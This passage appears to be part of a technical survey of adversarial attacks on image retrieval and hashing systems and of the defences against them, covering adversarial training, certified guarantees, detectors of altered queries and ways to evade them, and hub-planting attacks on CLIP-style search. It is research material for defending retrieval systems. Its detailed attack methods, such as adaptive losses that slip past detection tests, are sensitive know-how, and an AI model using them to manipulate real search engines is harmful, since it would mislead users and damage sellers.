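The group's later paper, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, explains that EST learns slowly because the attack doesn't control the direction of the shift. If a wrong picture lies too close to the query, the perturbation may push it away. The loss then drops to zero, and the network learns nothing from a useful triplet. A shifted picture can also land among pictures of another category, so the gradient pulls it the wrong way.

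During training, Panum and colleagues perturb only the matching picture, in the direction that raises the loss. They don't perturb non-matching pictures because pulling those closer can make training unstable. They use a single gradient step per picture in training to save time, and test with five PGD steps that push each query away from its nearest match. The table gives Recall@1 in percent for a 50-layer network trained with the contrastive loss, which compares pictures in pairs. Perturbations can change each pixel by at most about 2.5 brightness levels.

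| | Birds (CUB-200) | Cars (CARS196) | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean queries | 59.1 | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary training, attacked queries | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, clean queries | 58.2 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| Adversarial training, attacked queries | 20.3 | 35.7 | 53.6 |

The gain on product photos is large relative to the 5-point loss on clean queries. But a five-step attack is a weak test, and the perturbation budget is less than a third of the 8 levels that most later papers use.

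### Choosing how hard the triplets should be

The 2021 ranking paper replaced EST with the anti-collapse triplet (ACT). The attacker leaves the query unchanged and perturbs the matching and non-matching images to bring their descriptors together, and training then separates them. If the two descriptors coincide, they are equally far from the query and the loss equals the margin. The attack can't make the triplet any harder than that, so the training examples stay below the difficulty that tends to cause collapse.

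Zhou and Patel turned the difficulty into a setting. They define the hardness of a triplet as

H = d(q, p) − d(q, n),

which lies between −2 and 2 for unit-length descriptors. Their attack perturbs all three pictures to raise H, but stops once it reaches a chosen target. A target equal to the triplet's own hardness gives ordinary training, and a target of 2 gives the full worst case.

Their best schedule starts with mild perturbations and strengthens them as the network improves. With a margin of 0.2, the target is the negative of the previous training step's loss, but never below −0.2, the level at which the triplet loss just reaches zero. When the loss has fallen to 0.05, the target rises to −0.05, and a triplet perturbed to that level has a loss of 0.15. An optional term keeps the altered query closer to the original query than the matching picture is.

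Zhou and Patel compared these defences on an 18-layer network, using 8 PGD steps in training and 32 in testing, with a budget of 8 levels for both. The next table gives Recall@1 in percent for clean queries and for queries altered to move their descriptors as far as possible.

| | Birds, clean | Birds, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked | Products, clean | Products, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
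| No defence | 53.9 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| EST | 37.1 | 3.9 | 57.1 | 0.7 | 52.7 | 3.8 |
| ACT | 30.6 | 13.6 | 46.8 | 18.4 | 45.3 | 15.4 |
| Chosen hardness | 38.0 | 16.8 | 63.2 | 23.4 | 49.0 | 39.3 |
| Chosen hardness, extra term | 37.2 | 17.1 | 61.7 | 31.2 | 48.3 | 38.6 |

EST performs poorly even when tested against the same kind of attack it was trained on. Training it with 32 steps instead of 8 made it worse on the bird dataset, where Recall@1 on clean images fell to 8.5%.

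Controlling the hardness gives the best results under attack, but it still greatly reduces accuracy on clean queries for two of the three collections. The bird model loses about 16 points on clean queries and still finds a correct first result for only one attacked query in six. The car model seems to lose no accuracy on clean queries, but the undefended model was trained on randomly chosen triplets, while the defended one used a more selective rule. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of their advantage on clean queries comes from this rule. When they trained ACT with the same rule on the birds, its clean Recall@1 rose to 42.8%, but its Recall@1 under attack fell to 8.3%.

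The defence works better against a rival who tries to bury a product. Without it, a perturbed product photo that started in the top 1% dropped to 99% of the way down the list. With the version that includes the extra term, the photo dropped only to 4.8%, but that is still far past the first page of results, so the seller loses nearly all the visitors. An attacker could also push the original first result out of the top four for about 98% of bird queries and 55% of product queries.

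### A robustness score that a useless network can pass

Both papers summarise robustness with the Empirical Robustness Score, which averages the results of nine white-box attacks on a scale from 0 to 100. These include the four ranking attacks and the targeted mismatch attack of Tolias and colleagues. On the bird images, the score was 3.8 without a defence, 7.9 with EST, 31.3 with ACT and 33.5 with Zhou and Patel's full method.

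The robustness score can mislead on its own, because a collapsed network does well on some of the attacks. In one of Zhou and Patel's experiments, a constant hardness target of 0 made the bird model collapse, so that its descriptors were nearly all the same. Perturbations could hardly move them, and the model's robustness score was 29.7 even though its clean Recall@1 was only 0.8%, about the same as guessing among 100 kinds of bird.

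The full method also shows a milder form of this. On the bird images, the extra term raised the overall score by about one point. But under the targeted mismatch attack, it also raised the similarity between an altered picture and a random target from 0.57 to 0.81, close to the undefended model's 0.88. Zhou and Patel attribute this to a greater tendency to collapse, which makes the embeddings of even unrelated clean pictures more similar.

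Later defences change other parts of the training. *Advancing Deep Metric Learning with Adversarial Robustness* adds training images altered to match several targets at once. It passes clean and altered images through separate normalisation layers because the two produce different statistics inside the network. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) studies systems that cluster images instead of ranking them. It finds that defences adapted from classifiers work poorly there, and that its own method, EAT, does much better on images of birds, cars and clothes.

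### A label for a hash code

Hashing networks usually learn from pairs of images marked similar or dissimilar, so there is no obvious code that the network should learn to assign to an altered image. Wang, Zhang, Lu and Xu published the first adversarial training method for these networks in *Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing* (2021). The method, which later papers call ATRDH, alters each training image towards a randomly chosen category, then trains the network to restore the similarity between the altered and original images.

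Wang, Lin and Li (2023), in *CgAT*, argue that a random target category seldom gives the most damaging perturbation. They also want a definite code for the network to aim at. For each training picture, they look for the code b that is close to the codes p_i of similar pictures and far from the codes n_j of dissimilar ones. It minimises

cost(b) = Σ w_i d(b, p_i) − Σ v_j d(b, n_j),

where d is the Hamming distance and w_i and v_j are weights. Since d(b, h) = (K − b·h)/2, the cost is a constant minus half of

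Σ b_k s_k, with s_k = Σ w_i p_ik − Σ v_j n_jk,

where k runs over the K positions. Each bit of b appears in only one term of this sum. The cost is therefore lowest when every b_k has the same sign as s_k, which gives

b = sign(Σ w_i p_i − Σ v_j n_j).

The centre code, like the anchor code, comes from a vote on each bit, but each dissimilar picture counts against its own bit values. The weights give the similar and dissimilar groups equal influence, so the dissimilar pictures can't outweigh the similar ones by number alone.

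Suppose a training picture has nine similar pictures and ten dissimilar ones. The first two rows show how many have +1 in each position, with the average bit in brackets.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pictures | 6 of 9 (0.33) | 8 of 9 (0.78) | 2 of 9 (−0.56) |
| Dissimilar pictures | 9 of 10 (0.80) | 5 of 10 (0.00) | 4 of 10 (−0.20) |
| Difference | −0.47 | 0.78 | −0.36 |
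| Anchor code | + | + | − |
| Centre code | − | + | − |

In the first position, the centre code takes the sign that better separates the two groups, as ProS-GAN's prototype code does. The vote takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't need the network that ProS-GAN uses to learn its code. This matters when the codes change throughout training.

An untargeted attacker can make the query's code differ from the centre code in as many bits as possible. The ideal result is the centre code with every bit flipped, which best combines distance from the similar pictures with closeness to the dissimilar ones.

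The same code gives the network its training target. CgAT minimises

loss = ordinary hashing loss − (λ/K) b·f(x′),

where x′ is the altered picture, f(x′) holds the network's outputs and λ is usually 1. In each round, it computes the centre codes, alters the pictures with seven PGD steps to flee them, and updates the network to bring the altered pictures back. It then recomputes the hash codes for the next vote. Attack and training now pull on the same quantity in opposite directions, as they do for a classifier.

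### What the hashing defences cost and gain

Wang, Lin and Li tested 32-bit models built with the hashing method DPSH. The table gives mAP in percent at a perturbation budget of 8 levels. "Best older attack" is the lowest mAP from six earlier attacks, including HAG, SDHA and DHTA. The ATRDH figures come from Wang, Lin and Li's own rerun of that defence.

| | No defence | ATRDH | CgAT |
|---|---|---|---|
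| Flickr-25K, clean | 84.0 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| Flickr-25K, best older attack | 19.3 | 38.2 | 49.9 |
| Flickr-25K, centre-code attack | 17.0 | 28.0 | 37.9 |
| NUS-WIDE, clean | 82.2 | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| NUS-WIDE, best older attack | 17.2 | 46.1 | 63.0 |
| NUS-WIDE, centre-code attack | 9.9 | 30.8 | 54.4 |
| MS-COCO, clean | 60.5 | 48.0 | 54.1 |
| MS-COCO, best older attack | 9.2 | 29.2 | 40.4 |
| MS-COCO, centre-code attack | 8.9 | 22.6 | 34.2 |

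CgAT lowers the score on clean queries by 6 to 10 points, and the model keeps between half and three quarters of the remaining score under the centre-code attack. CgAT beats ATRDH in every comparison. The comparison under the centre-code attack is somewhat tilted towards CgAT, which trains against that attack while ATRDH does not, but CgAT also leads under the older attacks. A larger λ makes the model more robust but lowers its score on clean queries, until at λ = 2 robustness falls too.

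*Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, presents SAAT, a very similar defence built around a "mainstay code". This code comes from the same vote, except that a similar picture counts for more when it shares more labels with the training picture. SAAT also adds a small penalty that pushes the network's outputs towards +1 or −1. The next table gives mAP in percent, averaged over four code lengths, for clean queries and for queries under a 100-step attack guided by the mainstay code.

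| | Flickr-25K, clean | Attacked | NUS-WIDE, clean | Attacked | MS-COCO, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.0 | 14.7 | 77.5 | 11.9 | 56.8 | 10.8 |
| ATRDH | 72.0 | 32.9 | 66.1 | 38.7 | 50.6 | 23.3 |
| SAAT | 72.8 | 39.6 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 32.0 |

On NUS-WIDE, SAAT scores nearly 12 points higher than ATRDH under attack, but 5 points lower on clean queries and 17 points lower on them than a model with no defence. Yuan and colleagues also tried targeted attacks. With 32-bit codes, SAAT lowered the t-MAP of their own targeted attack from 74 to 39 on NUS-WIDE, but only from 89 to 77 on Flickr-25K, where even unperturbed queries score high.

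No single test has included both CgAT and SAAT. The closest comparison is on NUS-WIDE, where both papers used DPSH with an 11-layer network and a 100-step attack of the same type. CgAT scored 72.1 on clean queries and 54.4 under attack, while SAAT scored 76.7 and 44.4. The two methods may just strike different balances between performance on clean queries and robustness to attack.

### Stronger attacks and what survives them

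Weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. CgAT's mAP on Flickr-25K was 77.5 under ProS-GAN, slightly above its score for clean queries, but only half as high under the centre-code attack. Testing with ProS-GAN alone would have suggested complete protection.

Wang, Bai and colleagues made this complaint about the field in general, arguing that hashing had no reliable and efficient attack to serve as a benchmark because the older ones were too weak or too slow. Their pharos-guided attack pushes an image's hash code away from what they call the pharos code, which is again the weighted vote. Their formula for weighting shared labels differs slightly from SAAT's, but all three votes give the same code when every picture has a single label.

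The attack also gives the most weight to bits that still agree with the pharos code. To measure agreement, it multiplies the network's output for each bit by the matching bit of the code, which gives a number from 1 (firm agreement) to −1 (firm disagreement). It ignores any bit whose number falls below −0.8. This refinement lowered mAP on ATRDH models by less than a point at 32 bits, so most of the attack's strength comes from the vote.

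On undefended models, the attack was only slightly stronger than HAG and SDHA, because those two already made retrieval results very poor. The difference was larger on models trained with ATRDH. The table gives mAP in percent for 32-bit codes.

| | Clean | HAG | SDHA | Pharos-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-25K | 73.3 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 33.8 |
| NUS-WIDE | 65.9 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 42.2 |
| MS-COCO | 50.9 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
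| Seconds per picture | – | 0.6 | 1.6–1.7 | 0.04 |

The pharos-guided attack is faster mainly because it uses 100 steps where HAG uses 2,000. When every attack had only 20 steps, it still led by 5 to 6 points. Defended models take longer to attack, so a test with too few steps overstates their robustness. The pharos-guided attack levelled off after about 20 steps on an undefended model but about 50 on one trained with ATRDH.

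ATRDH therefore keeps a real but reduced benefit on these three collections, but the benefit nearly vanishes on others. On Cifar-10, mAP fell from 62.7 to 13.5, little better than the 10 or so of a random ordering. With the hashing method CSQ on NUS-WIDE, it fell from 75.5 to 14.8, compared with 6.9 for the undefended model. Yuan and colleagues also trained ATRDH with CSQ on a network of the same size, but got very different figures: 57.6 for clean queries and 30.4 under their own attack. Results for this defence evidently depend heavily on how it is rerun.

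Wang, Bai and colleagues did not attack CgAT or SAAT by name. But the centre-code and mainstay-code attacks in the CgAT and SAAT papers are almost the same as the pharos-guided attack without its refinement, and they also ran for 100 steps. So the lowest figures in the two tables above are a fair estimate of the retrieval accuracy that remains under attack, though perhaps about a point too high. For CgAT, these figures are 37.9 on Flickr-25K, 54.4 on NUS-WIDE and 34.2 on MS-COCO.

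One result is a reason not to rely too heavily on these evaluations. Wang, Bai and colleagues also trained a model on NUS-WIDE against their own attack, the strongest of those tested, using essentially the same loss as CgAT. Under that attack, the model scored 26.7 with 16-bit codes, 37.7 with 32 bits and 49.7 with 64, compared with 37.5, 42.2 and 39.5 for ATRDH. It therefore did worse than ATRDH at the two shorter lengths, whereas CgAT had beaten ATRDH by over 20 points on the same collection at 32 bits. Different networks and hashing methods may explain some of this discrepancy. The evaluations also aren't independent, because Xunguang Wang co-wrote all four papers, including the one that introduced ATRDH.

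### Whether the attack adapts to the defence

The pharos-guided attack adapts to the defended network in a limited sense, by using that network's gradients and taking its vote from that network's hash codes. This is the most important adaptation against adversarial training, because the defence changes only the weights and adds no step that could hide the gradient.

But the attack uses the same loss, threshold and number of steps on every model, with a single random start per picture, so it isn't tailored to the weaknesses of any one defence. Like the anchor code, the pharos code may represent a category poorly when the category's pictures form separate groups, so moving the query away from that code may leave it close to some of those pictures. An attacker could try several codes for each query, or run every known attack and keep whichever does the most damage. Each published average covers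 only one attack, so the score against such an attacker could only be the same or lower. Only a certified guarantee, which proves a limit on what any perturbation within the budget can do, would rule out a stronger attack.

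## Certified guarantees and detection of altered queries

A certified guarantee gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the result. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, proved the first one for image search. Their method can be added to existing networks, but the distance it certifies is far smaller than the perturbations used in typical attacks. A search engine can also test each query for tampering and refuse suspicious ones. This takes much less computation and catches most known attacks, but it provides no guarantee.

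### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a query photo of a tower is at distance 0.4 from the nearest correct picture in the gallery and 0.9 from the nearest wrong one. Wu and colleagues call the difference the margin:

d = distance to the nearest wrong picture − distance to the nearest correct picture.

Suppose a query's descriptor is 0.4 away from the correct picture's and at least 0.9 away from every wrong picture's, a gap of d = 0.5. If a perturbation moves the query's descriptor by 0.2, the correct picture is at most 0.6 away and every wrong picture is at least 0.7 away, so the correct picture still ranks first. In general, it ranks first as long as the descriptor moves by less than d/2.

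The harder part is limiting how far a perturbation can move the descriptor. Wu and colleagues do this by replacing the network's descriptor h(x) with an average over noisy copies of the picture:

g(x) = average of h(x + z),

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. This adapts randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for classifiers. A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over the noisy copies. Descriptors can't vote, so RetrievalGuard averages them.

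Averaging works because two similar pictures have largely the same noisy copies. Only the copies that don't overlap can pull the two averages apart. With Gaussian noise, the overlap depends only on σ and on the length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. This gives

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2F(2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1),

where F is the greatest length a descriptor can have and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The first result is safe if the right-hand side is less than d/2. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

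r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F)).

The margin d is now measured between averaged descriptors. Wu and colleagues normalise the network's descriptors, so F = 1. With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the term in brackets is 0.5625 and Φ⁻¹(0.5625) is 0.157, so r is 0.2 × 0.157, or about 0.031.

### The radius compared with an attack

Wu and colleagues use 224 × 224-pixel images with colour values from 0 to 1. Each image has 150,528 values, so even a faint change to all of them produces a perturbation with a large Euclidean length.

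| Change to the picture | Length |
|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel, by 8 levels | 0.031 |
| Every colour value, by 1 level | 1.5 |
| Every colour value, by 2.5 levels | 3.8 |
| Every colour value, by 8 levels | 12.2 |

A radius of 0.031 covers a change of 8 levels to a single colour value, but not 9. The usual attack can change every colour value by up to 8 levels, so its total perturbation can be up to 390 times as long as the radius.

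A larger margin or more noise can't close this gap. Two averaged descriptors are never more than 2 apart, so d is at most 2 and r is at most 1.35σ. The strongest noise Wu and colleagues tried was σ = 1, which limits r to 1.35, so none of their certificates could cover a change of one level to every value. The standard deviation of that noise also equals the whole brightness range, which leaves little of the picture for the network to recognise.

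The true resistance may be greater than the certified value, because the formula has to hold for the worst possible network. Using an artificial one-dimensional example that reaches the limit exactly, Wu and colleagues show that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the network.

They measured certified Recall@1, the share of queries whose first result is correct and whose certified radius exceeds a given length. They plot it for product photos, birds and cars but don't give the numerical values. With weak noise, many queries had short certified radii but none had long ones, while strong noise gave longer radii for fewer queries. Training the network on noisy pictures improved the results for product photos at every noise level.

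An engine can't compute the exact average, so it must estimate it from random samples. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took about 3 minutes on one graphics processor. They also subtract the possible sampling error from the margin. With their settings, this error is about 0.07, which lowers the radius in the example from 0.031 to 0.027. With 10,000 copies, the error would be about 0.22. At that sample size, 14% of the queries with a correct first result got no certificate, compared with about 4% for 100,000 copies.

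The gallery pictures also need averaged descriptors. Computing them at 3 minutes each would take one processor 125 days for a gallery of 60,000 product photos, but this has to be done only once. The 3 minutes for every query are a bigger obstacle, because people expect a search engine to answer immediately.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate covers only the category of the first result. The attacker can still change which photo of the tower comes first, and the other results can all be wrong. The guarantee would therefore not prevent most of the damage from an attack that reorders products or removes all but one of the correct results. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for longer lists to future work.

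The guarantee also assumes that the gallery stays the same. A seller who alters a listing, or an advertiser who plants a new picture, changes the distances used to calculate the margin. A planted picture doesn't have to be a slightly altered copy of another picture, so limits on perturbation size don't apply to it.

Calculating the margin also requires knowing which gallery pictures are correct matches, which is possible for a labelled benchmark but not for an arbitrary user's photo.

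### Cheaper and larger certificates

Sampling is unnecessary if the network limits how far descriptors can move. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a network whose descriptor never moves farther than the picture does, and tested it on image retrieval. By the d/2 rule, a margin of 0.5 would then give a radius of 0.25, eight times RetrievalGuard's in the example. However, such a strict limit may reduce the margins between pictures.

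Other methods keep the noise but change what they certify. *Center Smoothing* (2021) examines the outputs around each picture, which can give a better certificate than a bound that must hold for all pictures. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) certifies classifiers that compare a descriptor with one typical descriptor per class. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to CLIP's image encoder.

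The certified guarantees that cover the largest image changes come from copy detection, where a system only has to decide whether two pictures match. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate existing image hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Their training method passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer, and penalises a wide range of possible output hashes. All 10,000 test photos, each 64 × 64 pixels, were guaranteed to match their originals after any change of up to 8 levels per pixel. Yang and colleagues could certify only 0.01% of the photos for a network with ordinary adversarial training.

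False matches are harder to rule out. Certification against them was feasible only for small handwritten digits, where 95% of the pictures passed, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. On photos, the attack still produced a false match for 19% of pictures, though it used larger perturbations than the network was trained to resist.

A certificate against missed matches is useless if the hash matches everything. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two CertPHash networks on 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures. The network based on PhotoDNA matched about 6% of the pairs, and the one based on Facebook's PDQ matched all of them. They used the same matching threshold for every hash they tested, which may not suit the PDQ network. Still, its result resembles that of the collapsed retrieval networks, which scored well on robustness because they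 gave every picture the same descriptor.

The DualShield defence works with existing hashes, including NeuralHash. To decide whether two pictures match, it adds noise to both 5,000 times and takes a majority vote. The owner of a picture also alters it by up to 16 levels before publishing, so that later copies match it more firmly.

DualShield certified an average radius of about 0.299 for all eight hashes. This is the most that 5,000 samples can certify at its noise level of σ = 0.1, even if every noisy pair matches. Using 100,000 samples would raise the limit only to about 0.38. The pictures are 512 × 512 pixels, so changing every value by one level produces a perturbation of length 3.5, more than ten times the certified radius.

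DualShield resisted much longer perturbations in practice. The table gives the average success rate (in percent) of attackers who knew the hash and the defence.

| Length of the perturbation | 40 | 90 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change per colour value, in levels | 12 | 26 | 52 |
| Success against DualShield | 0.1 | 4.6 | 30.8 |

Without the defence, the average over the three lengths was 98.6%. Smoothing alone lowered it to 43.8%, and also altering the pictures before publication lowered it to 11.8%. That second step can't protect pictures already in circulation, such as those in the databases NeuralHash was meant to check. The published attack settings also don't list averaging gradients over the noise, a standard way to attack a randomised defence, so a better attack might succeed more often.

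The DualShield defence made ordinary copies harder to recognise for some hashes. Without it, the copy-detection model SSCD missed 0.5% of mildly edited copies. With it, SSCD missed 23.6%, mainly after cropping or rotation.

### Three signs of an altered query

An engine can look for traces that attacks leave in the hash code instead of making the network robust. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023) took this approach in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* after adversarial training worked poorly for them. Their best adversarially trained model scored 77 on clean Cifar-10 queries and only 13 under attack.

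The distance test measures the average Hamming distance between a query and its top results. An ordinary query lies close to images of its own category, while an untargeted attack usually moves the query to an empty part of the code space.

Suppose every category has a single 64-bit code, and the codes of any two categories differ in about half their bits. The number of differing bits then has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4. An ideal untargeted attack flips every bit of the query's code, so a category that differed from the query in 30 bits now differs in the other 34. The altered query is therefore 64 bits from its own category but still about 32 bits from each of the others. Its distance from any given one of them is within three standard deviations of the mean, or 20 to 44 bits, with 99.7% confidence. With many categories, the nearest may be slightly closer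 than 20 bits.

In practice, hash codes are less regular and attacks rarely flip every bit. An ordinary photo of something the network was not trained on may also lie far from every category. Xiao and colleagues set their thresholds using benchmark images, so the test might raise more false alarms on a public search engine.

The distance test can't catch a good targeted attack, because the altered query's code lies among the codes of genuine pictures in the target category. The quantisation test catches most of these attacks by measuring the quantisation loss, which is the total difference between the network's outputs and the code. For an ordinary picture, the outputs might be 0.9, −0.7, 0.8 and −0.9, which differ from the code (+1, −1, +1, −1) by a total of 0.7. A targeted attack keeps pushing each output towards +1 or −1, so the loss falls almost to zero, and the engine rejects queries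 whose loss is suspiciously low.

The blur test compares the network's outputs for the query and a blurred copy. Blurring removes fine detail, which changes the outputs more for most altered pictures than for ordinary ones. The engine rejects a query that fails any of the three tests.

Xiao and colleagues tried this on a 50-layer hashing network, with attacks of up to 8 levels. They set the thresholds so that 5% of ordinary queries raised a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of altered queries that went undetected.

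| | Blur test, untargeted | Blur test, targeted | All tests, untargeted | All tests, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar-10 | 11.6 | 26.9 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| MS-COCO | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The blur test accounts for most of the detection on the three larger collections. In a separate test with a budget of 32 levels, adding the quantisation test raised detection of targeted attacks by 14 percentage points on average, and adding the distance test raised detection of untargeted ones by 5 points. A rival detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality missed only 0.1% of targeted attacks on NUS-WIDE, but 25% of untargeted ones.

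Each search took less than 50 milliseconds, including the extra pass for the blurred copy. False alarms are a bigger problem than search time. If an engine received a million queries a day and 100 of them were altered, it would catch nearly all of those 100 but also reject about 50,000 ordinary queries. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

### When the attacker knows the tests

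An attacker who knows about the tests can include them in the loss. Xiao and colleagues did this by minimising

loss = distance to a target code − λ₁ × quantisation loss + λ₂ × distance to the blurred copy.

The first term places the query among genuine pictures, which also defeats the distance test. The second keeps the outputs away from +1 and −1, and the third makes the blurred copy of the query give the same result as the query itself. These goals conflict. At the setting that evaded detection best, the engine detected about 40% of the altered queries, but only about 45% of the attempts produced a working attack. If these rates are independent, roughly a quarter of attempts both worked and escaped detection.

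A slightly smaller λ₁ gave the detection rates below, in percent, with 10% false alarms and a budget of 32 levels.

| | Cifar-10 | ImageNet | MS-COCO | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur test alone | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three tests | 95.6 | 88.2 | 46.5 | 62.0 |

The blur test alone became useless, flagging fewer altered queries than ordinary ones, because the attack had made the altered queries unusually stable under blurring. The combined tests still caught most attacks on the collections with one label per picture, but missed about half on MS-COCO. The attacker had four times the budget used in the earlier test, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker knowing the tests.

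An owner could also run the quantisation and blur tests on new gallery pictures before indexing them. Another sign of a planted hub is that it turns up in too many unrelated searches.

### Resizing, filtering and compressing queries

An engine can also process every query to try to destroy any perturbation, without trying to detect it. The evidence is clearest for resizing. Halving the size of the attacked landmark photos of Liu, Zhao and Larson restored most of the lost score, but made results for clean queries somewhat worse. An attacker can partly offset resizing by optimising over several sizes, as Tolias and colleagues did. If an engine always resizes in the same way, the attacker can predict that step and include it in the attack.

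Xiao and colleagues compared the blur test with two other filters on hashing engines, again with 5% false alarms. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, missed 7% to 54% of targeted attacks. Non-local means, which averages similar patches from different parts of the picture, missed 2% to 18%. The measurements for blurring and similar filters on hashing engines cover how often filtering exposes an attack, but not whether the filtered query would return the right pictures.

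The compression tests on image hashes measure whether an ordinary compressed copy still matches its original. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the unprotected hashes missed less than 1% of copies on average after mild compression, blurring, cropping and other edits. A copy-detection system could therefore probably compress every query without missing many more copies, but this doesn't show that compression would remove a perturbation. An attacker who knows the compression settings could also optimise the picture so that the perturbation survives.

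## Which attacks carry over to joint image-text retrieval

CLIP and similar models let people search for pictures with words. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length. Training on captioned pictures moves each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. When someone searches for "a dog on a beach", the search engine computes the phrase's vector and returns the gallery pictures whose stored vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. The engine can use the same stored vectors when a search starts from a picture.

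An attacker can't alter another user's text query, but can often add an image to the gallery. Attacks on text-to-image search therefore resemble the older work on planted images more than the larger body of work on altered queries.

### Cross-modal hashing

Attacks on image-text search predate CLIP. In cross-modal hashing, one network turns pictures into hash codes and another turns texts into codes of the same length, so that the codes for a picture and its tags differ by only a few bits. In 2019, Li, Deng and colleagues presented the first attack on these systems in *Cross-Modal Learning with Adversarial Samples*. The attack alters a query picture so that it retrieves the wrong texts but still retrieves the right pictures. They reasoned that an ordinary image search would easily catch a query that failed at both.

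Let h′ be the code of the altered picture, t the code of a text, and Γ = ½ h′·t. Each text adds one term to the loss:

- log(1 + exp(Γ)) if it shares a label with the picture
- log(1 + exp(−Γ)) if it does not

Minimizing the total pushes the image away from matching texts and pulls it towards unrelated ones. Similar terms with the signs reversed keep it close to images of the same kind. The attack requires access to the network's weights. The table gives mAP in percent before and after the attack for two hashing models with 32-bit codes.

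| | Flickr-25K, picture query | Flickr-25K, text query | NUS-WIDE, picture query | NUS-WIDE, text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCMH | 74.9 → 52.1 | 79.7 → 56.1 | 60.7 → 45.7 | 61.4 → 37.1 |
| SSAH | 80.5 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 58.9 | 66.0 → 46.0 | 67.7 → 35.1 |

The text attack has no practical counterpart in a modern search engine. The attacked models represent a text as a list of 1,000 or more numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. The attack adds small fractions to these numbers, which a user can't do by typing words.

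The attack is also weaker when it has to preserve image-to-image search. Without that requirement, image queries on Flickr-25K did 15.7% worse at finding texts, but their mAP for finding other images fell from 67.4 to 42.0.

Later attacks don't need the model's weights. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval*, train a substitute model and send the target a limited number of requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *BACH*, estimate the gradient by trying random changes. BACH alters only pictures, because people easily notice changes to text. With 32-bit codes, it cut the mAP of picture queries on DCMH from 74 to 62 on Flickr-25K and from 66 to 44 on NUS-WIDE. At its published settings of 800 rounds with 50 random directions each, it would need about 40,000 requests per picture. It also needs the system to return hash codes, not just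 a list of results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attack Against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval*, added a targeted version, which still aims at a category label.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

Nearly all the hashing attacks rely on category labels to define which results count as correct, to choose the reference pictures for an anchor code and to set the attacker's goal. A search for "two dogs fighting over a red frisbee" belongs to no category, and in the usual test collections each caption has exactly one correct picture. In DiffHash, Liu, Zhou and colleagues replaced the label with a written description, but the system they attacked still compared only images. On a CLIP-style engine, the attacker can describe the goal with any set of sentences.

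Hamming thresholds also lose their importance when an engine ranks pictures by cosine similarity and always shows the top ten. Such an engine has no equivalent of the 5-bit limit that made targeted attacks on hashing so difficult for Xiao and Wang. Cosine similarity is a smooth function of the pixels, so the attacker doesn't need tanh or any other replacement for the sign function.

### Aiming at the centre of many queries

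High-dimensional collections often contain hubs, which are items that come up in unusually many searches. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues turn any picture into a hub. The attacker collects some typical queries, scales their vectors q_i to length 1 and averages them:

c = (1/n) Σ q_i.

PGD then alters the picture to raise the cosine similarity between its vector and c. In most tests, the attack used 100 queries, 1,000 steps and a budget of 16 brightness levels.

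The average c has the same role as the anchor code of Bai and colleagues. If the altered picture has the unit vector v, its average similarity to the queries is

(1/n) Σ v·q_i = v·c,

which is largest when v points in the same direction as c. If every entry of v has to be +1 or −1, the best choice is to give each entry the sign of the matching entry of c, and this is a majority vote. The three four-bit codes in the earlier example average (⅓, ⅓, −1, ⅓), which has the same signs as their anchor code (+, +, −, +).

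Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 photos from MS-COCO, with their 25,000 captions as queries. They used 100 random captions to make each hub. On average, a hub ranked first for 85.1% of the captions with ImageBind, a model that places images, text, sound and other inputs in one space. That is over 21,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

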